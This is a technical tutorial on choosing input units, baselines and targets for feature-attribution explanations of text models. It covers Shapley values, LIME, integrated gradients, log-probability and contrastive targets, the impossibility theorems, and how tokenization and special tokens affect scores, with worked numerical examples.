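# Choosing Input Features and Baselines for Attribution Explanations of Text Models

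## What an attribution score measures

A feature-attribution method explains one output of a machine-learning model by splitting the input into parts and giving each part a number, the attribution score, for its effect on that output. In a text, the parts can be word fragments, words, phrases, sentences or the fields of a prompt template. A part that gets its own score is called a unit here and an "input feature" in much of the literature. The score is positive if the unit raised the output and negative if it lowered it.

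Such scores can reveal when a model gets the right answer for a bad reason. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) examines a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. It classified 94% of held-out posts correctly, but for one post the scores attributed its prediction to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the classifier had learned a coincidental pattern in the dataset.

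The attribution score for "Posting" compares what the classifier did with the word in the post to what it would have done without it. "Without it" could mean that the word is deleted, replaced with a blank marker, or replaced with another word. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that importance makes sense only relative to such a counterfactual input. The text or value used for the comparison is called the baseline. Whoever computes the score must first choose both the units and the baseline.

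### How a language model turns text into numbers

A program called a tokenizer prepares text for a language model by cutting it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words ("spending" may become "sp" and "ending"), and looking up each token's number in a fixed vocabulary. The model then replaces each number with an embedding, a list of real numbers that it learned in training. Press (2025), in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, puts the vocabulary of a small academic model at about 32,000 tokens and each embedding at 4,096 numbers. For the leading models of 2025, the rough estimates are 100,000 to 200,000 tokens and 16,000 to 20,000 numbers per embedding.

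The embeddings pass through a stack of layers that mix information between positions. From the result a generative model computes one number for every token in the vocabulary, the token's logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities for the next token:

$$P(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_{j=1}^{V} e^{z_j}}$$

Here $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. To generate text, the software picks a token using these probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the model again.

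The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. This product shrinks quickly as the answer gets longer, so researchers add the tokens' log probabilities instead. If the two tokens of an answer have probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, the log probability of the answer is −0.69 − 1.61 = −2.30. Values closer to zero mean a more probable answer.

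Autoregressive language models learn to predict each token from the earlier ones, while masked models learn to fill gaps using the words on both sides. In an example from *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2025), the sentence is "The early bird catches the worm". An autoregressive model predicts "catches" from "The early bird" alone, whereas a masked model is given "The [MASK] bird catches the [MASK]" and predicts the missing words. Today's large generative models are autoregressive. The best-known masked model is BERT, which developers typically turn into a classifier by adding an output layer and fine-tuning it, which means training it further on labelled examples. According to *BERT* (2018), the paper that introduced the model, the [MASK] symbol never appears during fine-tuning. This will matter later because [MASK] looks like a ready-made way to blank out a word.

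### Target, input and baseline

An attribution method explains a single number, the target $f$. For a classifier this can be the logit of the predicted class. For a generative model it is often the log probability of a particular answer, though other targets suit other questions.

The rest of the notation here follows Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, who describe the language-model functions of Captum, an open-source explanation library. The input $X$ consists of $d$ units, and $D$ is the set of all of them. The baseline $B$ holds one reference value $B_i$ for each unit. For any set $S$ of units, the mixed input $X_S$ keeps the units in $S$ and takes the rest from the baseline:

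$$(X_S)_i = \begin{cases} X_i & \text{if } i \in S \\ B_i & \text{if } i \notin S \end{cases}$$

Keeping every unit gives $X$, and keeping none gives $B$. If the reference value is an empty string, taking a unit from the baseline deletes it. There are $2^d$ possible mixed inputs for $d$ units, so two units allow four and twenty allow more than a million.

Many mixed inputs are texts that nobody would write, and a model may respond to them erratically. Hase and colleagues call an input out-of-distribution when it does not come from the distribution of the model's training data, or of its fine-tuning data if it was also fine-tuned. They imagine a developer who fine-tunes BERT to classify the sentiment of single words from a dictionary and then scores each word by replacing it with [MASK]. Each score equals $f(\text{word}) - f(\text{[MASK]})$. But the fine-tuning data included no lone [MASK],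 so the classifier was never trained on what to output for it. $f(\text{[MASK]})$ therefore depends largely on the random starting weights and the training settings, and it affects every score.

Such a score is still accurate in one sense. Hase and colleagues grant that, for a given trained model, the replacement undoubtedly caused the change in output. They object that readers assume the score reflects what the model learned about the word from data, when part of it reflects the model's random initialisation.

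### Four ways to compute the scores

The simplest method is leave-one-out, also known as feature ablation or occlusion. It replaces one unit with its baseline value, leaves the others alone and records the change in the target:

$$\phi_i = f(X) - f(X_{D \setminus \{i\}})$$

Removing one unit at a time takes one run of the model per unit, plus one for the full input. This method can miss the effects of units that interact. Suppose a review calls a film "superb" and "wonderful", and the target equals 3 if at least one of those words is present and 0 otherwise. Removing either word alone changes nothing, so both get a score of zero, even though removing both would lower the target from 3 to 0.

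Shapley values deal with this by trying each unit in many different companies. The idea comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Start from the baseline, put the units of the actual text back one at a time in some order, and note how far the target moves when unit $i$ arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that movement over all possible orders:

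$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[f(X_{S \cup \{i\}}) - f(X_S)\big]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the units in $S$ arrive before $i$. In the film review, whichever word arrives first changes the target by 3 and the other doesn't change it, so each word gets a score of 1.5. An exact calculation needs all $2^d$ mixed inputs, so software usually samples a limited number of orders. *Shapley in Context* (2026) applies this version, with a fixed baseline, to language models that estimate risk from financial text, to trace an estimate to its sources.

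LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, fits a simple model to the behaviour of the complicated one. It draws random subsets of the words in the text, represents each subset as a list of ones and zeros marking which words are present, and runs the original model on it. It then fits a linear formula to the results, and the formula's coefficients are the scores. The fit gives more weight to subsets that resemble the full text and allows only a limited number of words into the formula. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that LIME's usual weights do not in general produce Shapley values, but that one particular set does. Those weights favour subsets that keep nearly all or nearly none of the words, and they force the formula to match the model's output exactly for the full text and for the baseline. Kernel SHAP uses these weights to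 estimate all the Shapley values in one regression.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, took a different route with integrated gradients. A gradient measures how fast the target changes as one input number changes slightly. Gradients at the input itself can mislead: if a function climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards, its gradient at $x = 2$ is zero, even though moving from 0 to 2 clearly raised it. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

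$$\phi_i = (X_i - B_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(B + \alpha (X - B)\big)}{\partial X_i}\, d\alpha$$

For text, $X$ and $B$ in this formula are embeddings, because the formula uses points between the two, which don't exist for words. Software then adds the scores of all the numbers in a token's embedding to get the token's score. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps along the line usually approximate the integral to within 5%.

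Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree even when they use the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 3)$. Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, $x_1$ is always the smaller number, so integrated gradients credits it with the entire change of 1. Shapley values give each variable a half. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either result is "somewhat subjective", but they argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind to satisfy certain axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and gives four sets of axioms that do single out the method within a defined class.

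Both methods do have completeness in common. The scores add up to the difference between the target at the input and the target at the baseline:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i = f(X) - f(B)$$

Leave-one-out scores don't satisfy completeness (in the film review they sum to 0, while the difference is 3), and LIME's coefficients generally don't either. Completeness makes it easy to check the arithmetic of integrated gradients, because if the sum is off, the computation needs more steps. It doesn't determine how to divide the total among the units. Changing the baseline usually changes the total, since $f(B)$ is part of the equation.

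### Removal, behaviour and summary

Leave-one-out, Shapley values and LIME look like separate inventions, but they share most of their machinery. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, showed that 26 published explanation methods all work by simulating the removal of features, and that three choices specify each of them: how the method removes features, which behaviour of the model it analyses, and how it summarises the effects. The choices are independent, so any way of removing can go with any way of summarising. (Integrated gradients is not among the 26, because it moves all the inputs gradually instead of removing sets of them. It needs a baseline all the same.)

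The behaviour being explained is usually the model's prediction, but it can also be the error. If a classifier wrongly labels a scathing review as positive, the word "great" may raise both the score of the predicted class and the error. The word then counts as supporting the output if the method analyses predictions, but as harmful if it analyses accuracy.

Summaries are necessary because nobody can take in a million mixed inputs. Leave-one-out measures only the effect of removing a unit from the complete text. The opposite method measures only the effect of adding a unit to the baseline. Shapley values average over these two cases and all those in between, while LIME reports the coefficients of its fitted formula. Some methods give no scores and instead return a small set of units that is enough to produce a high output.

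Researchers disagree most plainly about how to remove units. A method can insert a fixed value, as in the definition of $X_S$ above. It can also average the model's output over many replacements, chosen either regardless of the remaining units or only from values that fit them. Or it can train a separate model for every subset of features. Covert and colleagues favour averaging over values that fit the remaining units, arguing that only this rule agrees with the standard axioms of probability.

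Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, object to that rule with a tiny data set. Their model outputs $y^2$ and ignores the other variable, $x$. In one rare case, $x$ and $y$ are both 5. In all other cases, $x$ is 1 and $y$ is 1 or 2. Learning that $x = 5$ therefore reveals that $y = 5$, and the averaging rule gives both variables the same score for that case, about 11.25. With a fixed baseline, $x$ gets zero. Which result is better depends on whether a score should describe the information a variable carries or how the model uses that variable. The second seems more natural for someone debugging a model, and the two could differ widely in text, where neighbouring words predict each other so well.

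The same dispute limits the mathematical case for Shapley values. They are the only scores that add up to the total, treat interchangeable units alike, give nothing to a unit that never changes the value, and add when two games are added. Software documentation and papers often cite this uniqueness as a reason for using them. But the theorem assumes that every set $S$ already has a value, and the removal rule determines those values. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that different set-ups, all of which produce valid Shapley values, give very different scores for the same prediction.

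### One phrase, two baselines

An invented example with two units shows how far the baseline alone can move the scores. The text is "not good", the units are "not" and "good", and the target is a sentiment score, negative for unfavourable text. One analyst removes units by deleting them. Another replaces "not" with "very" and "good" with "bad". The model returns these values:

| Units kept | Text with deletion | Target | Text with replacement | Target |
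|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | not good | −2 | not good | −2 |
| "not" only | not | −1 | not bad | +1 |
| "good" only | good | +2 | very good | +3 |
| neither | (empty) | 0 | very bad | −3 |

Two units can be added in only two orders, so each Shapley value is the average of two changes. Under deletion, adding "not" first moves the target from 0 to −1, and adding it second moves the target from +2 to −2. These changes of −1 and −4 average to −2.5, which is the Shapley value of "not". For "good" the changes are +2 and −1, which average to +0.5. The two Shapley values sum to −2, the target's value for "not good" minus its value for the empty text, as completeness requires.

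Under replacement, changing "very" to "not" raises the score by 4 before "bad" and lowers it by 5 before "good", so "not" has a Shapley value of −0.5. Changing "bad" to "good" raises the score by 6 after "very" and lowers it by 3 after "not", so "good" has a Shapley value of +1.5. The two values sum to +1, which is the score of "not good" minus the score of "very bad".

So "not" has the larger score under deletion and "good" has the larger score under replacement, with the same model, text and method. Neither analyst has made a mistake. The deletion scores divide up the fall of 2 from no text to "not good", while the replacement scores divide up the rise of 1 from "very bad" to "not good". These are different quantities, so the same word need not have the larger score in both. It would be a mistake to report that "good" is the most important word in the phrase without stating the baseline.

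The −0.5 for "not" is close to zero because the word moved the target by 4 or 5 points each time, but in opposite directions, so the effects nearly cancelled in the average. It does not mean that the word hardly matters. Leave-one-out scores are −4 for "not" and −1 for "good" under deletion, and −5 and −3 under replacement, so "not" has the larger effect with either baseline. The scores do depend on the baseline, but how much of that dependence is visible also depends on how the effects are summarized.

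*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) illustrates the same point with a product of two numbers, $f = x_1 x_2$, at the input $(1, 1)$. From the baseline $(0, 0)$, integrated gradients gives each number a score of 1/2. From the baseline $(1, 0)$, the scores are 0 and 1, because only $x_2$ changes between the baseline and the input. The paper describes this as disagreement without error and concludes that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

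Both answers are valid, but they are not necessarily equally useful. The deletion scores depend on the model's output for an empty text and for the single word "not". If the classifier was trained on full reviews, those inputs are out-of-distribution, and the 0 and the −1 may reflect chance more than anything it learned about negation. The replacement texts are all ordinary English phrases, so their values are probably easier to trust. However, replacement answers a narrower question. Someone who wants to know why the model gives "not good" a low score may have little interest in how the phrase compares with "very bad".

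## Deciding what the explanation should compare

Whether "very bad" is the right baseline for "not good" depends on what you want to find out, and so does the choice of target. Suppose a language model answers a question with "Paris". Someone may want to know what made "Paris" likely, or why the answer wasn't "London". These questions call for different targets, and a word in the prompt can get a high score for one and a score near zero for the other.

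### Logits, probabilities and log probabilities

Even for a single generated token, an explanation can target the token's logit, its log probability or its probability. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) scored the same prompt tokens for each target, keeping everything else fixed. The rankings agreed only moderately, with Spearman correlations of 0.47 to 0.62, where 1 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones. The five top-ranked tokens overlapped by 43% to 60%.

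This is surprising at first, since a token's log probability rises whenever its probability does. But gradient-based scores depend on how fast the target changes, and the three targets change at different rates. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

$$\log P(t) = z_t - \log \sum_{j=1}^{V} e^{z_j}$$

A word that raises every logit by the same amount raises $z_t$ but leaves $\log P(t)$ unchanged. The gradient of the probability is the gradient of the log probability multiplied by $P(t)$. At a single input, $P(t)$ is the same for every word, so multiplying by it can't change the ranking. Integrated gradients, however, adds up gradients from many points between the baseline and the text, and $P(t)$ varies between those points, so choosing the probability over the log probability can change the ranking.

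Raw logits are the hardest of the three to interpret. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) explains that adding a constant to all the logits leaves the predictions unchanged, so a token's logit can rise while its probability falls. In an invented vocabulary of two tokens, moving the logits from 3 and 1 to 4 and 3 raises the first token's logit by 1 but lowers its probability from 88% to 73%. The paper also warns that GPT-2's raw logit for the target token is around −100, so scores that have to add up to it explain an arbitrary offset. Its remedy is to subtract the average logit of the vocabulary, or to use the difference between two tokens' logits.

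Probabilities are easier to understand, but they compress effects near 0 and 1. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide to a technique that swaps values inside a model, notes that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Log probabilities solve this only at the low end. Going from 99% to 99.9999% changes the log probability by just 0.01, as *Forbidden Facts* (2023) notes, although the model's logits have to change a lot. The log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, rise from 4.6 to 13.8. *ContextCite* (2024), a method that traces a response to parts of its context, also uses log-odds, because the linear formula it fits can produce any number, while a probability has to stay between 0 and 1.

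Log-odds aren't always the better choice. If someone only cares whether an answer will appear, the step from 99% to 99.9999% is trivial, and a probability difference of about 0.01 describes it well. That small score would mislead a researcher who wants to find all the evidence that pushed the model towards the answer.

### Scoring a whole response

For a response made up of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the usual target is the sum of their log probabilities given the prompt $x$:

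$$f(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses this target, and so does Captum when the user supplies a response. The software changes the prompt and calculates how probable the same response would be, so the model doesn't have to generate a new one.

Leave-one-out scores for this target are easy to interpret because a difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) divides the response's probability given the full prompt by its probability without one token's information, then takes the logarithm. A score of 0.69 means that the token doubled the response's probability. *ContextCite* counts a source as relevant if leaving it out changes the probability by at least a factor of two.

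A single score for the whole response can hide opposite effects on its parts. Miglani and colleagues gave a model a description of Dave, a lawyer in Palm Coast, Florida, and examined why it might list golfing, hiking and cooking as his interests. The city had a Shapley value of +1.08 for golfing, −0.88 for hiking and −0.27 for cooking. These add up to −0.07, so someone who scored only the whole list could conclude that the city hardly mattered, even though it had a larger effect on golfing than anything else in the prompt. Scoring the parts separately needs no extra model runs, since each run already gives a probability for every token of the response.

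### Why this answer and not another

*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) proposed explaining why a model predicts one token instead of another, called the foil. The target is the difference between the two tokens' logits, which equals the difference between their log probabilities because the normalizing sum over the vocabulary cancels. Any constant added to all the logits also cancels, as does much of the influence that the two answers share. In "The capital of France is", the word "capital" probably makes both "Paris" and "London" more likely, while "France" favours only "Paris".

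Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, applied contrastive attribution to models' mistakes in standard benchmarks. One prompt asked for a travel itinerary without any commas, and Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, soon wrote a comma. The analysis compared the comma with " and" as the next token. The word "commas" in the instruction did not count against writing a comma in this model, but it clearly did in the larger Qwen3-4B.

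A suitable foil can be hard to find. Tan and colleagues looked for the first wrong token in each response and required a foil that led the model to a correct answer when it replaced that token. They also required a logit difference above 1, so the wrong token was at least 2.7 times as probable as the foil. Depending on the benchmark, only 17.0% to 40.7% of failures yielded a wrong token and foil that met these requirements. A mistake that builds up over many steps may have no single token whose replacement would have fixed it.

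### When the model returns only text

When a provider returns text without probabilities, the analyst has to let the model write a new response to each altered prompt and measure how similar it is to the original. A common measure is the cosine similarity of the two texts' embeddings, which is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction. Similarity can miss important differences in meaning, such as the one between "The drug is safe" and "The drug is not safe", which share almost all their words. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) instead uses BERTScore, which compares two texts through BERT's embeddings of their tokens. It evaluates its explanations with cosine similarity, so using that measure as the target as well would give them an unfair advantage. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro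 Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compares several such measures and recommends log probabilities whenever a model provides them.

New responses also introduce randomness. Language models usually sample their tokens, so the same prompt can produce a different response, and a different target value, on every run. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, worked out what this does to Shapley values. With two units $a$ and $b$, and with $v(S)$ for the target when only the units in $S$ are present, the values are

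$$\phi_a = \tfrac12\big[v(a) - v(\emptyset)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(a,b) - v(b)\big]$$

$$\phi_b = \tfrac12\big[v(b) - v(\emptyset)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(a,b) - v(a)\big]$$

When the two scores are added, $v(a)$ and $v(b)$ cancel, leaving $v(a,b) - v(\emptyset)$, so the scores satisfy completeness. But the cancellation fails if the software reruns the model each time the formula uses $v(a)$ and gets different values. If the first run gives 0.6 and the second 0.8, the scores add up to 0.1 less than they should.

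Storing the result for each set of units and reusing it restores completeness and saves runs. With ten units, an exact calculation then needs 1,024 runs instead of 10,240. Naudot and colleagues tested this on GPT-4.1-mini by having it name a disease from a list of symptoms. Across different numbers of symptoms, the scores from stored results agreed more consistently with the ordinary Shapley calculation than did those from two approximations that need less computation. However, they caution that storing results can make a model look less random than it is. Averaging several responses for each set of units makes the scores more stable, but it doesn't restore completeness if the software draws new responses each time it evaluates a set.

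The other two Shapley axioms they examine hold only conditionally. Two units get equal scores if they have the same measured effect in every combination, and a unit gets zero if it never changes the measured value. When responses are random, the measured value will usually change even when the unit added or removed has no real influence, so that unit's score can be pure noise even if all the scores add up perfectly. The log probability of a fixed response avoids this problem because calculating it involves no sampling.

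### Criteria for a baseline

Once the target is settled, an analyst can ask what the baseline should be like. There are five things to look for:

1. The model's output for the baseline should be neutral. Completeness makes the scores add up to $f(X) - f(B)$, so if $f(B)$ is far from neutral, they partly explain the baseline's output.
2. The replacement should carry no information about the unit it replaces. "Seattle" in place of "Palm Coast" still reveals that Dave lives in a city.
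3. The model should be familiar with texts like the altered one. Otherwise its output may be erratic.
4. The altered text should keep the original's length and grammar, so that the score does not include the effect of a shorter text or a broken sentence.
5. The comparison should answer the question. Swapping one city for another measures the contribution of that particular city, as Miglani and colleagues say. It does not measure the effect of naming a city at all.

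Neutrality is clearest for a difference between two answers, where it means that both are equally likely. The log probability of a response has no such midpoint. An empty prompt doesn't provide a natural zero either, because a language model still responds to an empty string. Naudot and colleagues therefore measure the output for the empty string instead of assuming that it is zero. Only measurement can show whether [MASK] and padding, which look neutral, are neutral for a particular model.

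It is often impossible to meet all five criteria at once. In an invented example, a company's classifier rates the urgency of customer messages from 0 to 1, and an average message gets 0.30. It gives "The charger caught fire" a rating of 0.90. An analyst wants a leave-one-out score for "fire" and tries three baselines:

| Baseline for "fire" | Altered text | Urgency | Score of "fire" |
|---|---|---|---|
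| deletion | The charger caught | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| placeholder | The charger caught [MASK] | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| another word | The charger caught dust | 0.05 | 0.85 |

Deletion adds no new word, but it shortens the text and leaves the sentence unfinished. The placeholder keeps the length and doesn't introduce an alternative to fire, but its score of 0.10 is hard to interpret. The classifier may have inferred the fire from "charger" and "caught", or it may be responding erratically to a symbol that wasn't in its training data. "Dust" produces an ordinary English sentence, but one that describes a harmless event and gets a rating far below average. Part of the 0.85 credited to "fire" is therefore due to "dust" lowering the urgency.

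Choosing a more natural word doesn't remove the conflict. The most natural word after "The charger caught" may well be "fire", and using it would give a score of zero. Miglani and colleagues describe how Captum can draw replacements from a list, such as common first names in place of "Dave". This makes the score depend less on one arbitrary substitute, but someone still has to choose the list.

So the last criterion, fit to the question, has to determine how much the others matter. If the company wants to know whether its classifier can tell dangerous faults from harmless ones, "dust" is a good baseline, because the information it carries is part of the question. Deletion would be better for someone shortening a long prompt who wants to know what happens without a certain sentence. The shortened prompt may be unusual, but the model will actually receive it, so the explanation should include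 any odd behaviour that results. A placeholder makes sense if people want to know how the model handles missing text and the model learned to handle it in training.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Even with a well-chosen baseline, attribution scores support only limited conclusions. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that any complete and linear method can do no better than random guessing when people use it to infer how a model behaves. Linear here means that if a model adds together a separate function of each feature, each feature's score is the one it would get from its own function alone. The result covers integrated gradients and SHAP, where SHAP means Shapley values that average over replacements chosen regardless of the remaining features. The proof also assumes that the class of possible models is moderately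 rich, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

An invented example with one feature shows how completeness can hide a model's behaviour. The baseline is $x = 0$ and the input is $x = 1$. Model A outputs $x$ itself. Model B's output climbs from 0 to 2 as $x$ goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls steadily, passing 1 at $x = 1$. Both outputs rise by 1 between the baseline and the input, so any complete method must give the feature a score of 1 in both cases. Yet increasing $x$ slightly above 1 would raise model A's output and lower model B's, a difference that cannot be seen from the score alone.

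"No better than random guessing" describes here how well a user can answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether increasing a feature would raise the output, by applying a rule to the scores. The rule's sensitivity is the chance that it answers yes when yes is correct, and its specificity is the chance that it answers no when no is correct. Guessing always gives a sensitivity and specificity that add up to 1. For example, a coin toss gives 0.5 for each, and always answering yes gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that no rule that uses only the scores can guarantee a higher total across all the models in the class.

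This applies to three practical tasks. The first is describing how the output changes near the input. The second is recourse, which means finding a change that would improve the outcome for someone, such as a rejected loan applicant. The third is discovering whether a model relies on a spurious feature, like the word "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier. All three depend on how the model behaves at values other than those of the input and the baseline, and models that behave very differently at those values can produce the same score.

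The theorem is about how little completeness and linearity guarantee to someone using the scores. Integrated gradients satisfies both properties, so Sarpong and Commey misread the theorem when they summarise it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

Once the task is stated precisely, a simpler approach is to run the model on the inputs that the task is about. One run at $x = 1.1$ distinguishes model A from model B. Bilodeau and colleagues report that repeated evaluations of this kind can outperform many attribution methods that are more complicated. A long series of runs takes a lot of compute with a large language model, but many questions about text need very few. One additional run is enough to find out how probable the same response would be if Dave lived in Seattle. Plain gradients can also succeed where integrated gradients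 fails, provided the change is small enough. The gradient at $x = 1$ is 1 for model A and −2 for model B, so its sign gives the right answer for both. The theorem does not apply to plain gradients because they are not complete.

Knowing something about the model in advance can also help. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could behave on other inputs, beyond what the prediction already reveals. They proved that SHAP scores are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but become informative when depth is limited. Gradients become informative when their size and rate of change are limited. These proofs concern tabular data, but they still give some reason for caution with language models, which are very complex and seldom come with such limits.

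The theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues describe what can happen in the worst case, so scores may still be a good guide to a particular model. The proofs cover continuous features. Bilodeau and colleagues state without proof that the results extend to discrete features, such as words, and their experiments use tabular data and images. Leave-one-out and LIME are not complete in general, so the theorems don't apply to them, though this doesn't make them reliable.

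The theorems also give no reason to doubt the comparison that a score reports. Under deletion, "not" had a leave-one-out score of −4 in "not good", because the classifier returned −2 with the word and +2 without it. Both numbers came from running the model, so calculating the score requires no guesswork. Using that −4 to predict what the classifier would return for "hardly good" does.

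## Choosing the units of text to score

In "not good", each word was one unit, and few people would divide the phrase differently. But in a longer prompt, an analyst can score the tokens, words, phrases or sentences, or the fields of the template behind it. *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability* (Rychener, Renard and colleagues, 2020) calls this choice crucial and often overlooked. The choice determines what a score refers to, how often the model has to run, and how far the altered texts depart from ordinary language.

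Scoring words can take far more model runs than scoring sentences. Rychener and colleagues' example passages average about 138 words in 5 sentences. For a passage of that length, leave-one-out needs 139 runs to score the words and 6 to score the sentences. Exact Shapley values would need about $3 \times 10^{41}$ runs for the words but only about 34 for the sentences. An analyst limited to 20 runs could try 58% of the possible combinations of sentences but practically none of the combinations of words.

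| Unit | A question it can answer | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| token | Did this digit matter? | highest | many fragments mean nothing by themselves |
| word | Did this name or negation matter? | high | removal often breaks the grammar |
| phrase | Did "Palm Coast" matter? | medium | someone has to decide where phrases begin and end |
| sentence | Which statement in a document mattered? | low | one score covers everything in the sentence |
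| prompt field | Which entry in a form mattered? | low | the text must have a template |

### How tokenizers split words

Tokens are the units the model reads, but they don't always match units of meaning, because a tokenizer splits text according to how common strings of letters are. Byte-pair encoding, a widely used method, starts from single characters and repeatedly joins the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a large collection of text, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Common words end up as one token and rare words stay in pieces. *More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "ailments", which BERT's tokenizer splits into "ai", "lm" and "ents".

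If a tokenizer splits "ailments" into "ai", "lm" and "ents", a score for "lm" is of little use to a reader. The score is also hard to trust, because removing "lm" leaves "ai" and "ents", a sequence that probably did not appear in the model's training data. Scoring single tokens makes sense when the question is about a fragment, such as a digit in a price or a misspelt ending. Otherwise, words are usually the smallest units worth scoring.

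Small units have an advantage when someone wants to check a detail. In *TokenShapley*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue that sentence scores are inadequate when users ask where a particular number, year or name in a response came from. Their method scores tokens and was 11% to 23% more accurate than the comparison methods on four benchmarks that required this kind of detail.

People can misread even word scores. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers sentences in which darker shading marked more important words, and asked how important a given word was to the model. The scores were random and the shading displayed them directly, but the 7,500 answers also depended on irrelevant factors such as word length, and workers rated short words lower. Showing the scores as bar charts removed the effect of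 word length.

### Special tokens and the model's own output

Software adds marker tokens to a chat model's input at the beginning of the text, around each speaker's name, and at the end of each turn. An explanation needs a rule for handling these markers because they can receive a large share of the attribution. *ADAG* (2026), a method for automatically describing a model's internal components, computed scores for neurons inside Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found that most of the attribution in the later layers went to the beginning-of-text marker.

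The paper suggests a link with attention sinks. Attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in these models, tends to go in large part to the first token, whatever that token is. The marker is the same in every prompt, so a high score for it does little to explain why a particular prompt produced its answer, and *ADAG* leaves it out.

*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* lists the tokens to skip in Llama models, including the markers for the beginning of the text, the speaker headers and the end of a turn, as well as a newline marker. Its software keeps these tokens in place while it alters the rest of the prompt, and ignores them when it compares two sets of scores.

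Keeping a token the same in the input and the baseline is better than scoring it and then hiding the score. When the token is kept the same, the displayed scores satisfy completeness, meaning that they add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline. If some scores are hidden, the rest no longer add up to that difference. Formatting needs a score only if the question is about formatting. For example, a developer whose prompt fails when the line breaks change should treat line breaks as units too.

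An attribution method also needs a rule for tokens the model has already generated, because they become part of the input for the next token. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". When the model predicts "noir", the words "Le chien est" are inputs and help predict it. But someone who wants to know which English word accounts for "noir" expects the answer "black".

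The paper measured this with integrated gradients on OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model, using 120 factual questions. When every token could receive a score, the model's own earlier output got 29% of the attribution and the question got 25%. Concluding from this that the prompt hardly mattered is a mistake the paper calls the self-attribution fallacy. To answer a question about the prompt, the analyst should hold the generated tokens fixed and score only the prompt. The same applies when the aim is to find the passage in a source document that led to a false statement in a summary.

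Holding the earlier output fixed hides indirect effects. If a sentence in the prompt caused an early mistake that then caused a later one, the scores for the later mistake leave out that influence. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, try to recover it. For every generated token, they also score the influence of the earlier generated tokens, then trace that influence back to the prompt. On tasks with several steps of reasoning, this improved faithfulness by up to 40% on average. However, their method sets negative scores to zero, so it cannot show that a unit counted against an answer.

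### Removing words or whole sentences

The main experiments comparing words with sentences date from 2020 and 2021 and used BERT and similar models, mostly as classifiers. Rychener and colleagues asked how far removing words or sentences takes a text from the texts a model normally sees. They made two altered versions of each of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, one without a random sentence and one without the same number of randomly chosen words, and compared BERT's embeddings of the original and altered passages.

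They used the Wasserstein distance, which is the least movement needed to turn one collection of points into another, counting both how many points move and how far. The distance from the originals was 8.6 after removing words and 4.1 after removing sentences. Scattered gaps therefore changed the embeddings about twice as much as a single gap of the same size.

In a second experiment, Rychener and colleagues removed either one sentence or only five words and trained a classifier to tell altered texts from unaltered ones by their embeddings. They tested four language models on texts from Wikipedia, Amazon reviews, Reddit and the *New York Times*. The classifier detected missing words much more easily than missing sentences. For most of the models, it detected a missing sentence barely better than chance, but with RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, it still detected many of the missing sentences.

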